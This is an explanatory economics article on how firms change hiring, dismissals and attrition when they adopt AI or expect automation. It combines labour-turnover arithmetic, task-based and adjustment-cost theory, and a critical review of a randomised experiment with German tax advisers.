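# How Firms Change Hiring and Dismissals When They Use AI or Expect Automation

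## How hiring, dismissals and departures change a firm's workforce

A firm's workforce changes when the firm hires people, when it dismisses them, and when they resign or retire. Artificial intelligence (AI) that can draft letters, answer customers or keep accounts may affect all of these, as may an employer's belief that machines will soon do such work. A firm that needs fewer people can dismiss some of them or stop replacing those who leave. A firm that does not yet know what staff it needs may hold back from both hiring and dismissing. Economists have begun to study which of these responses firms choose when they use AI or expect automation.

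In a German experiment reported in *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) told randomly chosen tax advisers how much of their staff's work existing technology could do. On average, there was no detectable change in how many people the advisers planned to hire or dismiss. But advisers who already used generative AI regularly (text-producing systems such as ChatGPT) lowered both their hiring and dismissal plans.

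Whether firms that respond in this way end up smaller is at first a matter of arithmetic.

### The workforce identity

Over any period,

change in staff = hires − dismissals − resignations − retirements.

This identity holds by definition, whatever the firm's reasons. A dismissal here means that the employer ends a worker's job. A separation is any departure, whether by dismissal, resignation or retirement. National statistics use slightly different categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* divides separations in the United States into quits, "layoffs and discharges", and a remainder that covers retirements, deaths, disability and transfers to another site of the same firm.

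Most departures are quits, not dismissals. American employers made 63.0 million hires in 2025 and recorded 62.8 million separations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Quits accounted for 38.0 million separations (61%), and layoffs and discharges for 21.2 million (34%), including the end of seasonal and short-term jobs. Because hires and separations were nearly equal, a modest change in either would have changed total employment considerably.

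The table shows how a hypothetical firm's workforce would change over one year under five policies. The firm starts with 100 people and loses 10 a year to resignation and retirement.

| Policy | Hires | Dismissals | Resignations and retirements | Staff at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace everyone who leaves | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Replace half of them | 5 | 0 | 10 | 95 |
| Replace all of them, dismiss five others | 10 | 5 | 10 | 95 |
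| Hire 14, dismiss four | 14 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Hire 11, dismiss one | 11 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

If the firm fills only half of its vacated posts, it shrinks by 5% without dismissing anyone, which economists call attrition. Dismissing five people and replacing everyone else who leaves brings the firm to the same size but affects different people. Five employees lose their jobs, whereas under attrition five jobseekers have to look elsewhere, probably without ever learning that the firm would have hired them.

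The last two rows show a firm that cuts hiring and dismissals by three each and stays at 100 people, though fewer people join and leave. When an employer plans to reduce both, the effect on the firm's size depends on which falls further. If hires drop by five and dismissals by three, the firm ends the year two people smaller than it would otherwise have been. Hiring and dismissing both cost money, so firms have a reason to avoid them when they are unsure how many staff they will need.

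All this assumes that resignations and retirements stay fixed, but in practice they change. People resign more readily when other employers are hiring. In the United States, hires fell by 1.5 million between 2024 and 2025 and quits fell by 1.3 million, while layoffs and discharges rose by 1.2 million. If resignations and retirements at the example firm dropped from 10 to six, hiring five people would shrink it by one person instead of five. Attrition can therefore slow when many firms are relying on it to reduce staff at the same time.

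In real records, hires minus separations only roughly equals the change in employment. *Using Monthly Employment Change to Verify Hires and Separations Data*, a note for employers who fill in the American survey, gives the example of a firm with 10 staff that makes five hires, has one separation and ends with 14, with the caveat that actual figures may not match exactly. One reason is that the survey counts employment in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, but hires and separations over the whole month. A firm's figures also exclude agency workers and outside contractors, whom statisticians count under the employer that pays them, so a company that stops using an agency after buying an AI system shows no change in its own workforce.

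### What machines could do, what firms use and what employers expect

Studies of AI and jobs often do not distinguish between how much work could technically be automated, how much firms use AI, and how much automation employers expect, even though each can change without the others.

Researchers usually measure technical possibility by splitting an occupation into tasks and judging each task. The figures that Brüll and colleagues showed to tax advisers come from the Job-Futuromat, a tool built by the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. It computes

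automatability = (core tasks that existing technology could do without a person ÷ all core tasks) × 100,

and gives every core task equal weight, however many hours it takes. Tax clerks score 100%, certified tax assistants 80%, tax advisers 62% and auditors 57%. Another common measure, exposure, sets a lower bar. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) treats a task as exposed if access to AI could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. Such a task may still need a person for the other half of the time.

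Neither measure forecasts job losses. The tax clerk occupation scores 100%, yet German employers had more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023.

People use AI at work for far fewer tasks than it could speed up. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up with records of how people use Claude at work. In computing and mathematical occupations, the ratings covered 94% of tasks and recorded use covered 33%. The gap is only approximate, because the ratings date from early 2023, when models could do much less, and the usage data exclude rival products. Still, some obstacles to use have little to do with what a model can do, such as legal limits, the need for special software and the need for a person to check the result. For example, authorising prescription refills is rated as fully suited to AI, but Anthropic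 had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

"Use" itself has no single meaning. Figures for the United States in late 2025, which Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, brought together for the Federal Reserve, run from 18% to 78%:

- About 18% of firms used AI.
- About 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, though only 12% did so daily.
- About 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI.

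These numbers are compatible because most firms are tiny, most people work for larger ones, and larger firms adopt AI more often. Survey wording also adds to the spread, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes an earlier gap between worker and firm surveys mostly to measurement. Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and an office manager who used a chatbot might well have thought that did not apply. The Bureau now asks about any business function. EIG (2026), a US policy research group, points out that suppliers build AI into specialised software, so some workers use it without knowing.

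A correct "yes" to a question about AI use can cover very different habits. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) distinguish workers who consult a chatbot from workers who hand over a task by writing standing instructions for an AI agent, a system that carries out a sequence of steps on its own. They matched about 888,000 sets of these instructions, published on the code-sharing site GitHub, to descriptions of occupational tasks. The match was weaker in the best-paid and most highly educated occupations, and technical feasibility could not explain the difference. People who publish on GitHub are not typical workers, so the pattern may not hold for everyone. The distinction matters for staffing because a firm that has handed over a whole task has much more reason to leave a post empty than one whose employees sometimes ask a chatbot for a draft.

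Workers who use generative AI are not a random sample of the workforce. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024 and found that 12% used generative AI in their jobs, with national figures ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. Workers in exposed occupations used it more, and the link between exposure and use was stronger among those with a university education, abstract work, or a say in how their workplace runs. Workplaces with many such workers probably hire and dismiss differently with or without AI, which is the main difficulty in any simple comparison of users with non-users.

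Expected automation is an employer's belief about how much of the firm's work machines can or will do. It can affect staffing before any machine does the work. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*, report from a survey of executives that companies were cutting staff in anticipation of what AI might soon do. Other firms use AI every day and expect to need as many people as before. In the German experiment, the researchers changed beliefs but not AI use. The regular users chose to use AI themselves, and their reasons may also affect how they staff their firms.

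### Plans and recorded outcomes

A hiring or dismissal plan is the number of people an employer expects to hire or dismiss over a stated period, often given as a share of current staff. Firms seem to predict their own use of AI fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% of American firms planned to be using AI within six months, and Allen found that about the same share were using it at the end of June. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses were using AI and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

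A firm's staffing plans deserve less trust than its plans to buy software, because the number of people it hires depends on its sales, on who resigns and on who applies, as well as on its own decisions. The wording of the question also matters. Brüll and colleagues asked tax advisers how many people they planned to hire in 2025, 2026 and 2027. For dismissals, they asked what the advisers would do "if tasks could be replaced by automation", and how many staff they would then reassign or dismiss. The answers about dismissals are therefore closer to statements about a hypothetical case than to plans.

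The researchers also checked respondents' behaviour by linking them to the job advertisements that Germany's Federal Employment Agency collects. This check covers April to August 2025, a small part of the three years in the plans, and advertisements don't always lead to hires. The researchers made no similar check for dismissals.

### Four statistical terms

*Random assignment* means that chance alone decides who receives a treatment. In the German experiment, each respondent had an equal chance of being placed in any of four groups. Three groups saw official automatability figures, and the fourth saw only their own estimates. The groups should therefore be similar on average in everything else, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the information.

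A *percentage point* is the unit for the difference between two percentages. When the Census Bureau broadened its question, reported AI use rose by 10.6 points in professional services and by 7.5 points in manufacturing. Relative to its earlier level, reported use rose more in manufacturing (159%) than in professional services (47%), because a smaller share of manufacturers had reported using AI before the change.

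Among tax advisers who saw no official figures, planned hiring over the three years averaged 13.6% of staff, with a *standard deviation* (a measure of how widely values spread around their average) of 15.9 percentage points. Since planned hiring can't be negative, a spread that wide means that many firms planned little or no hiring and some planned a lot. The median firm had nine employees, so hiring one clerk would equal 11% of its staff.

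A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. When the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but also with every other value in the interval. The estimated effect of the information on the probability that a tax firm advertised a job was +0.15 percentage points, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.50. Brüll and colleagues conclude that this rules out even moderate effects. That is true in percentage points, but only 1.3% of firms advertised a job, and relative to that base the interval runs from a fall of about 15% to a rise of nearly 40%.

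### Kinds of evidence

Information experiments, such as the one with tax advisers, give the clearest evidence of how a change in beliefs affects plans. They cannot show what happens when a firm starts to use AI unless researchers also assign AI use at random.

Surveys of employers cover far more firms, and researchers can use them to ask directly why a firm has cut or kept staff. But respondents have to guess what they would have done without AI, and senior managers may feel some pressure to present AI as a source of savings.

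To study the effects of AI use, researchers compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not. Adopters tend to be larger, among other differences, so researchers can mistake the habits of large firms for effects of AI. Following the same firms before and after adoption accounts for differences that stay constant over time. It does not separate the effects of AI from those of other changes made at the same time, such as when a new manager introduces AI and a hiring freeze in the same month.

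Payroll records and job advertisements show what firms did rather than what they planned. However, staff totals cannot distinguish fewer hires from more dismissals, and advertisements cover only hiring. Unemployment figures can miss a hiring slowdown altogether, as Anthropic notes, because young people who fail to find a first job may stay in education or leave the labour force.

Interviews can reveal a manager's reasoning, which payroll records don't contain, but only at the few companies that agree to talk. Layoff announcements are public and dated, but they often include a reason that suits the company. They also cover only dismissals, so a firm that shrinks from 100 people to 95 by leaving posts empty has nothing to announce.

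## What economic theory predicts for hiring and dismissals

A firm that starts to use AI has to decide how many people it wants to employ and how to reach that number. Economists have mostly studied these decisions separately, using models of automation for the first and models of adjustment costs for the second. Adjustment costs are what a firm pays to recruit, train and dismiss people, and most models of them are much older than generative AI. It takes both kinds of model to explain why an employer might cut hiring and dismissals at the same time, as the regular AI users in the German experiment planned to do.

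### How automation changes the demand for labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a set of tasks, each of which falls to people or to machines. Making a shirt takes spinning, weaving and dyeing, but also design, accounting and sales. An industry automates when machines or software take over tasks that people used to do. To work out what this does to the demand for labour, they start from an identity:

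wage bill = value added × labour share.

Value added is what an industry earns from its sales after paying its suppliers, and the labour share is the fraction of value added that goes to workers. Automation lowers the labour share because people do fewer of the tasks, which is called the *displacement effect*. But automation also makes production cheaper, so the industry produces more and needs more people for the tasks that machines can't do. This is called the *productivity effect*.

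Either effect can be larger. Suppose workers receive 60% of an industry's value added, and automation lowers their share to 54%. Value added has to grow by 11% to keep the wage bill unchanged. The wage bill falls by 5.5% if value added grows by 5%, and rises by 8% if value added grows by 20%.

How much value added grows depends on how much money the machine saves. Software that does €100 worth of clerical work displaces the clerk whether it costs €95 or €10, but it saves €5 in the first case and €90 in the second. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore consider "so-so technologies" more dangerous to employment than brilliant ones. One of their examples is automated customer service, which has replaced human staff but is widely considered poor. By the same reasoning, automation is more likely to raise the demand for labour where workers are scarce and expensive, because each replacement saves more.

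New technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines, as computers did with database design and computer security. This *reinstatement effect* raises the labour share and, in the model, always increases the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement cut American labour demand by 0.48% a year and reinstatement added 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement cut it by 0.70% a year and reinstatement added only 0.35%. They infer these figures from changes in the labour share that wages and the cost of capital cannot explain. Because they assume competitive markets, their method would count a fall in the labour share caused by firms' growing market power as displacement.

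AI's effect on a single firm's demand for labour depends largely on whether the firm has more work to do. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, apply the task model to junior and senior staff in a firm whose output is fixed. Higher productivity then reduces the demand for labour unless the firm can easily substitute one task for another. If AI lets junior staff do 25% more per hour on the tasks they still have, and the firm needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, it needs 20% fewer junior hours for those tasks. An opposing effect, which they call reallocation, arises because AI helps junior staff more than senior staff on a given task, so juniors can take over some of the seniors' work. In their model, juniors still lose out overall if tasks are hard to substitute for one another and AI's extra help to juniors is modest.

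None of this shows how a firm reaches its new size. The task model has no resignations, recruitment costs or severance pay, and Acemoglu and Restrepo do not separate a lower wage bill into lower pay and fewer jobs. Yet firms do treat hiring and dismissals differently. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) found that technical hiring fell at companies that adopted an AI coding assistant, while separations did not change.

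### Hiring as an investment

In 1962 the economist Walter Oi argued that labour is a "quasi-fixed factor", meaning that part of its cost is fixed, like the price of a machine, and part varies with use, like an electricity bill. He split the fixed part into hiring costs, such as recruitment and payroll processing, and training costs, which include the time of experienced staff who teach new employees (reprinted in Uneasy Money's *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle*, 2016). A firm pays these costs at the start and recovers them only if the new employee stays long enough.

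What matters to the firm is the employee's surplus, the value of what the person produces minus the wage. Take a worker who yields a surplus of €6,000 a year. The firm discounts future income at 5% a year, and each year there is a 10% chance that the worker resigns. The worker is then worth

€6,000 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10) = €40,000.

Surplus in later years counts for less because the firm has to wait for it and because the worker may have left by then, so the quit rate has the same effect as an interest rate. If recruiting and training this person costs €20,000, the firm should hire as long as the expected surplus, discounted for both, is greater than that.

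The hiring cost can also be spread over time. At a combined rate of 15%, €20,000 is equivalent to €3,000 a year, so with a wage of €40,000 the firm hires only someone who will produce at least €43,000 a year. Once the firm has spent the money, the cost no longer affects whether it keeps the worker. In *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor*, Oi (1983) states that firms hire until a worker's product equals the wage plus the yearly share of the fixed cost, but keep workers as long as their product exceeds the wage alone. The firm in this example would therefore keep an employee who produces €41,000 a year, even though it wouldn't hire a new one who would produce the same amount.

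The rule also explains why firms keep workers through short slumps. Suppose the firm would take a one-off loss by keeping the €40,000 worker through a slump. Dismissing the worker and hiring a replacement afterwards would cost €20,000, so the firm should accept any loss smaller than that. Economists call keeping workers for this reason labour hoarding. According to *The Genealogy of the Labor Hoarding Concept* (Biddle, 2014), the idea entered mainstream economics in the early 1960s as an explanation of why output per worker falls in recessions.

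How far this applies to small employers is debatable. Oi concluded that training specific to one firm matters only in companies with a thousand or more employees. The median firm in the German experiment had nine employees. But a small firm still has to find, interview and train people, which takes time that a partner could have spent on work billed to clients.

### Firing costs and the inaction range

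Dismissals cost money too, in severance pay, notice periods and legal procedures. Suppose that dismissing a worker costs €10,000 and that the firm pays nothing if the worker resigns. If the firm waits a year, it saves 5% interest on the €10,000, or €500. There is also a 10% chance that the worker resigns during the year and the firm never pays, which is worth €1,000 on average. The firm will therefore keep a worker who loses it up to €1,500 a year.

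At a wage of €40,000, the firm hires people who will produce more than €43,000 and dismisses those who produce less than €38,500. Between these figures, in the *inaction range*, it does neither, though its workforce can still shrink as people leave. *Firm Dynamics, On-the-Job Search* calls this the "natural wastage region". In its model, employees can look for other jobs while working, and they quit at the highest rate when their firm is in this region.

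*Firing Costs and Labour Demand* (Bentolila and Bertola, 1990) models what a firm should do when demand for its product rises and falls unpredictably. It finds that firing costs discourage firing more than hiring, and that they slightly increase average employment in the long run. Hiring is discouraged less because any firing cost comes later and may never be paid. If a dismissal costs €10,000, a firm that dismisses someone today pays the full amount, but a firm that hires someone today and expects to cut the job in ten years counts the cost as only about €2,200, since the payment is far off and the worker will probably have resigned first.

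### Adding the chance of automation

Now suppose the employer comes to believe that there is a 20% chance each year that software will take over the €6,000 worker's job and make it worthless to the firm. Leave severance aside for the moment. The worker's value falls to

€6,000 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20) ≈ €17,100.

An employee is then worth €17,100 to the firm, less than the €20,000 cost of hiring one, so the firm stops hiring. It does so whenever the yearly chance of automation exceeds 15%. But it keeps its present employees, because it has already paid to hire them. Dismissing them now would lose the €17,100 that each is still worth, and the firm can dismiss them later if the software arrives.

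With a severance cost of €10,000, hiring becomes less attractive still. Each year there is a 20% chance that the firm will have to pay it, which takes €2,000 off the expected surplus:

(€6,000 − 0.20 × €10,000) ÷ 0.35 ≈ €11,400.

With severance pay, the firm stops hiring once the yearly chance of automation exceeds 10%. But severance also gives the firm more reason to keep its present staff. It raises the gain from keeping a worker rather than dismissing them today from €17,100 to about €21,400, because dismissal now costs €10,000.

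The table gives the thresholds in each case, with a hiring cost of €20,000 throughout.

| Case | Value of a new hire | Firm hires if yearly surplus is above | Firm dismisses if yearly surplus is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation, no severance | €40,000 | €3,000 | €0 |
| 20% chance of automation, no severance | €17,100 | €7,000 | €0 |
| No automation, €10,000 severance | €40,000 | €3,000 | −€1,500 |
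| 20% chance of automation, €10,000 severance | €11,400 | €9,000 | −€1,500 |

Expected automation raises the hiring threshold and leaves the dismissal threshold where it was. This holds for any chance of automation. Write s for the yearly surplus, k for the discount and quit rates added together, a for the yearly chance of automation and F for the severance cost. The firm keeps a worker if

(s − aF) ÷ (k + a) ≥ −F,

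which simplifies to s ≥ −kF. The chance of automation drops out, because the firm will have to pay severance if the job is automated whether or not it acts early. All it gains by waiting is the interest and the possibility of a resignation.

If anything, expected automation should lead to more dismissals. A firm that would have accepted a one-off loss of up to €20,000 to keep a worker through a slump will now accept only €17,100, because the worker is now worth only that much to the firm. Some firms may also find it disproportionately expensive to dismiss many people at once, and so start early. That would partly explain the anticipatory job cuts that executives described to Davenport and Srinivasan.

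Hosseini and Lichtinger offer a two-period model of the same decision as an explanation of why junior employment began to fall so soon after the release of ChatGPT. A firm that expects to dismiss people in the second period adds the discounted cost of severance to the cost of hiring in the first. Severance accounts for the whole effect in their model because hiring is free in the second period. In the example above, €22,900 of the fall in value comes from the shorter life of the job and €5,700 from severance, so expectations can reduce hiring even where dismissal costs nothing. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that they cannot test their explanation directly with their data.

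### How uncertainty widens the inaction range

Expected automation lowers a firm's average estimate of what a worker will be worth. Uncertainty can affect hiring even if that average doesn't change, because it gives the firm a reason to wait.

Suppose a firm can spend €20,000 to hire someone whose work is worth €24,000. It hires, because it gains €4,000. Now suppose an AI product due in six months will make that work worth either €44,000 or €4,000, with equal odds. The average is still €24,000, so hiring today still gains an average of €4,000. But if the firm waits, it can hire in the good case and choose not to in the bad one. It then gains €24,000 half of the time, or €12,000 on average. That is €8,000 more than hiring today, or about €6,200 more after subtracting the roughly €1,800 in surplus that the firm misses while it waits.

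The same uncertainty can also make the firm put off a dismissal. Suppose the firm expects to lose €14,000 in total by keeping an employee, and severance costs €10,000. Without uncertainty, the firm dismisses the employee and saves €4,000. Now suppose the firm will learn from the product whether keeping the employee would bring a loss of €34,000 or a gain of €6,000, with equal probability. If the firm waits, it pays €10,000 in severance in the bad case and keeps the employee in the good one, for an average loss of €2,000. Waiting is again worth €8,000 more than dismissing the employee now, minus about €1,000 in losses over the six months.

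*The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (Bloom, 2009) builds this reasoning into a model in which firms decide on staff and investment every month, with adjustment costs estimated from data on American companies. In the model, when uncertainty doubles, firms need better business conditions before they hire and worse ones before they dismiss anyone. Wages would have to fall temporarily by 25% to make firms as willing to hire as they were before.

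Bloom then simulated a sudden rise in uncertainty that fades with a half-life of two months. Most simulated business units froze hiring, and employment fell because people kept leaving, at an assumed rate of 10% a year. Hiring began to recover within about four months, and employment later rose temporarily above its previous trend. Bloom concedes that employment would fall less if people resigned less often after such a shock, as they probably would. However, uncertainty about AI may last for years, and the model's thresholds move even further when the rise in uncertainty is permanent.

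Once large changes in business conditions happen, however, they push more firms past the thresholds for hiring or dismissing workers, so both hiring and dismissals rise. An employer who finally learns what AI can do for the firm may therefore hire or dismiss many workers in a short time.

*Adjustment Costs, Uncertainty and Employment Inertia* (Bell, 1996) extends the Bentolila and Bertola model to firms that believe demand may jump back towards its normal level at any moment. These firms hire less in good times and dismiss less in bad times, and employment becomes considerably more persistent. An employer who suspects that enthusiasm for AI will pass has a similar reason to keep the workforce as it is.

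There is some evidence that uncertainty affects staff numbers in practice. Choi, Furceri and Yoo (2024) compared industries and countries that differ in how hard it is to reverse hiring and firing, and found that uncertainty affects how many people have jobs more than how many hours each of them works.

### Other reasons to keep existing staff

A firm may have more work for its people to do. Suppose a firm of 100 expects 8% more work next year and 10 departures. Without AI, it has to hire 18 people. If AI raises everyone's output by 8%, it needs to hire only 10. The firm can also move people whose tasks it automates to the extra work. For example, an accounting firm might plan to dismiss three bookkeepers and hire three people to advise clients. If AI helps the bookkeepers do the advising, the firm cancels three dismissals and three hires, and stays the same size. This resembles the reallocation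 effect in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, although that effect operates between junior and senior staff.

Scarce labour has a similar effect, but it works by raising the cost of replacing workers. If the cost of finding and training a replacement rises from €20,000 to €45,000, the firm will no longer hire someone worth €40,000. It will also accept a one-off loss of up to €40,000 to keep an employee worth that much, compared with €20,000 before. Recorded hires and dismissals should both fall, but hiring plans might not, because employers may still plan to fill posts that nobody has applied for. Scarcity also makes automation more profitable, so firms that are short of staff may be more likely to adopt AI, and researchers could then mistake the effects of the shortage for effects of AI.

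If a firm normally replaces the people it dismisses, fewer dismissals lead to less hiring, though the fall in dismissals must itself have another cause. Less hiring can also lead to fewer dismissals, because some new recruits turn out not to suit the job and are dismissed. If one new recruit in ten fails probation, a firm that hires 10 fewer people will dismiss about one fewer.

### What each mechanism predicts

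The predictions below compare each firm with the same firm in the absence of the mechanism.

| Mechanism | Hiring | Dismissals | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure substitution: AI does the work and the firm has no more to produce | Falls | Rise if the firm cuts more posts than people leave; otherwise no change | Fewer staff, same output |
| Greater uncertainty | Falls | Fall | Staff numbers drift down through attrition; hiring or dismissals pick up once the uncertainty ends |
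| Expected automation | Falls | No change, or a small rise | Staff numbers drift down through attrition; dismissals may follow when the software arrives |
| Growing workload handled by existing staff | Falls | Fall | More output from about the same number of staff |
| Scarce labour | Recorded hires fall; plans may not | Fall | Posts stay vacant for longer; wages rise |
| Less replacement hiring because the firm dismisses fewer people | Falls | Fall, for some other reason | Staff numbers stay the same |

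Hiring falls in every row, so a fall in hiring alone does not show why an employer is holding back. Dismissals are more informative. An employer that both hires and dismisses fewer people is probably not just replacing people with AI. Expected automation explains the lower hiring, but the fall in dismissals requires another reason to keep people, such as uncertainty, extra work or scarce labour.

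The relative sizes of the drops in hiring and dismissals also help identify the cause. Expected automation could explain a large drop in hiring with a small drop in dismissals, because a firm with fewer new recruits has fewer of them to dismiss. If hiring and dismissals fall by similar amounts, that explanation no longer works, and reassignment or reduced replacement hiring becomes more plausible.

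Uncertainty can explain the plans of the regular AI users in Germany only if the official figures left them less sure how many staff they would need. Figures that made them more sure would have narrowed the inaction range and made them readier to hire or dismiss. The waiting argument also does not fit the survey's hypothetical question about dismissals very well, because respondents had to imagine that the technology had already arrived. Once it has arrived, a firm can dismiss people, move them to other work or wait for them to resign, and its choice depends heavily on how much other work it has.

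## The randomised experiment with German tax advisers

Staff at tax firms spend much of their time on bookkeeping, payroll and tax returns, which software can already partly do. Job titles in the industry are standard across Germany, so nearly every worker's job has an official automatability score. Brüll and colleagues also had a complete list of possible respondents, because every practising tax adviser in Germany must be listed in the official register.

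### Who took part and what they saw

Between November 2024 and April 2025, the researchers emailed more than 80,000 addresses from the register. After removing retired advisers, professors, corporate tax departments and implausible answers, they had 1,736 respondents, about 2% of the addresses. Three-quarters of the respondents were self-employed, 32% were women, and the average age was 51. The sample mostly resembles the profession in sex, age and region, but advisers with an interest in AI may have been more likely to reply.

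The survey opened with a video in which the president of the Federal Chamber of Tax Advisers said that ChatGPT had narrowly passed an exam for tax clerks and asked whether AI would put the profession out of work or relieve its staff shortage. The control group also saw the video, so all respondents had automation in mind, which may have reduced the later differences between groups.

Respondents then estimated what percentage of the core tasks in four occupations a machine could do in 2024. A computer then placed each of them in one of the four groups:

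- The control group saw only their own estimates.
- The lower-skilled group saw their estimates next to the official figures for tax clerks (100%) and certified tax assistants (80%).
- The higher-skilled group saw the figures for tax advisers (62%) and auditors (57%).
- The combined group saw all four figures.

On the next screen, everyone entered new estimates, whether or not they had changed their minds. They then answered questions about staffing, finances, training and AI. The median respondent finished in under 12 minutes.

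### What the official figures measure

The figures are Job-Futuromat scores from the Institute for Employment Research (IAB). According to IAB's *Frequently Asked Questions (F.A.Q.)*, experts listed the core tasks of each occupation using training regulations and job advertisements. For each task, three coders independently looked for a computer or computer-controlled machine that could do it fully automatically. Only core tasks count, so a baker's score covers making dough but not decorating cakes.

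The score measures only technical feasibility. IAB notes that employers may keep people on work a machine could do because people are cheaper, more flexible or better at it, or because there are legal or ethical barriers. A tax adviser can therefore accept the 100% figure for tax clerks and still see no reason to dismiss any.

iwd's *Mensch oder Maschine* (2019), an article from a German economic news service, criticised the scores for fitting badly with actual demand for workers, because new technology usually replaces single tasks and occupations adapt. Even so, IAB cites research showing that employment tends to shrink or grow more slowly in highly automatable occupations.

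The scores also described the technology of 2022, although the chart named the "Job Futuromat 2024" as its source and the survey asked about 2024. A newer assessment couldn't have raised the score for tax clerks, but it might have raised those for advisers and auditors, since Kuhn and Seibert (2025) report in *Digitalisierung der Arbeitswelt* that AI can now replace many expert tasks too.

### How far beliefs moved

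Almost all respondents initially guessed below the official figures. Some 99.3% did so for tax clerks and 97.7% for tax advisers, with slightly lower shares for certified tax assistants (93.9%) and auditors (89.1%). For tax clerks this was nearly inevitable, because guesses could not exceed 100%.

In the combined group, the average estimate rose by 13.1 percentage points for tax clerks, 12.2 for certified tax assistants, 9.1 for tax advisers and 9.3 for auditors. Estimates in the control group barely changed. Because participants were randomly assigned to see the figures or not, the information almost certainly changed their answers.

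However, the advisers only partly adopted the official view. Brüll and colleagues do not report average starting estimates, but their regression results imply an average of roughly 50% for tax clerks. If that is right, advisers who learned that the official figure was 100% moved only about a quarter of the way towards it.

Oddly, respondents in the higher-skilled group, who saw no figure for tax clerks, raised their estimate for tax clerks by 8.6 points more than those in the lower-skilled group, who saw that tax clerks score 100%. The researchers interpret such changes as learning across occupations. Advisers who find out that a machine could do 62% of their own tasks may well conclude that it could do even more of a clerk's, but that does not explain why the direct figure had less effect. Estimates for advisers and auditors also rose more, on average, in the group that saw no figures for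 them, so a simpler explanation may be that the two groups' labels were accidentally swapped. Such a swap would not affect the results for the combined group.

### Plans and expectations

The table gives the main results. Each effect is the change that Brüll and colleagues attribute to an average update in beliefs.

| Outcome | Control-group average | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Planned hiring, 2025–2027, as a share of staff | 13.58% | No detectable change |
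| Dismissals, 2025–2027, as a share of staff, if automation could replace tasks | 23.05% | No detectable change |
| Change in revenue through AI | +12.19% | +1.6 points |
| Change in profit through AI | +10.35% | +2.6 points |
| Change in costs through AI | +1.74% | −0.6 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Change in average hourly wage over 12 months | +6.28% | +0.3 points |
| Plans training or investment in automation skills | 76% | About +5 points |
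| Plans to adopt AI | 71.15% | +9.4 points |
| Advertised a job, April to August 2025 | 1.3% | +0.15 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

The 23% average for dismissals comes from a hypothetical question. As a forecast, it would be startling in an industry that cannot find enough tax clerks. The question also covered reassignment, but the researchers report no results for that part. Those results would have been useful because reassignment is one of the few mechanisms that could lower both hiring and dismissals.

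The revenue, profit and cost questions were about changes "through the use of AI". Tax advisers who had just become convinced that machines can do more of the work would probably give larger numbers, whatever they expected for the firm as a whole. The hiring question was not worded this way. Higher expected revenue with unchanged hiring plans is therefore weaker evidence of growth without extra staff than it first appears.

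Respondents also don't seem to have worked out the financial figures very carefully. When a firm's revenue grows by a larger percentage than its costs, its profit must grow by a larger percentage than either. Yet the control group expected AI to raise revenue by about 12%, costs by 2% and profit by only 10%. Many may have simply subtracted the cost percentage from the revenue percentage.

Brüll and colleagues conclude from the small wage effect that employers intend to keep most of the gains. This fits an earlier finding by Rostam-Afschar and Strohmaier that a rise in regulated fees for German architects and engineers increased employers' incomes but not their employees' wages. But the wage and profit effects are hard to compare, because the wage question covered wage growth from all causes over the next 12 months, whereas the profit question concerned only AI and had no time limit.

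Other answers suggest that the respondents expected automation to change the work. After an average update, they were 4.8 percentage points more likely to expect new tasks in prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI systems) and 3.9 points more likely to expect them in legal technology. The share who saw automation as an opportunity rose by 5.4 points from 72%. Many wrote that they still hired tax clerks because clients want confidentiality and personal explanations. Some clients still bring in a year's receipts and expect someone to sort them.

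The adoption result may be based on a small sample. There are two published regressions for plans to adopt AI, one with 1,408 respondents and one with 301, and the coefficients in the smaller one fit the 9.4 points better. Such plans can still be informative. In a separate experiment by the economist Manuel Menkhoff, firms eventually carried out their stated adoption plans.

### Why revenue depends on serving more clients

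German law sets fees for many of a tax adviser's standard services, usually based on the value of the matter rather than the hours worked. Steuerberaterkammer Stuttgart's *Beispiele zur Berechnung einer konkreten Gebühr nach der Steuerberatervergütungsverordnung* (2020), a set of worked examples from a regional chamber of tax advisers, includes an application for a wage-tax allowance. The adviser could charge a client who earned €20,000 a year between €37.95 and €151.80 for this service.

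If a firm charges €100 for such an application and AI cuts the time it takes from an hour to half an hour, the firm's revenue per hour of that work doubles to €200. But the client still pays €100, so the firm's total revenue rises only if it uses the spare half-hour for another client. Brüll and colleagues therefore interpret higher expected revenue as a sign that firms plan to serve more clients. They report that an average update raised expected growth in revenue per hour by 7.3 points for tax clerks, 5.8 for certified tax assistants, 3.6 for tax advisers and 4.1 for auditors.

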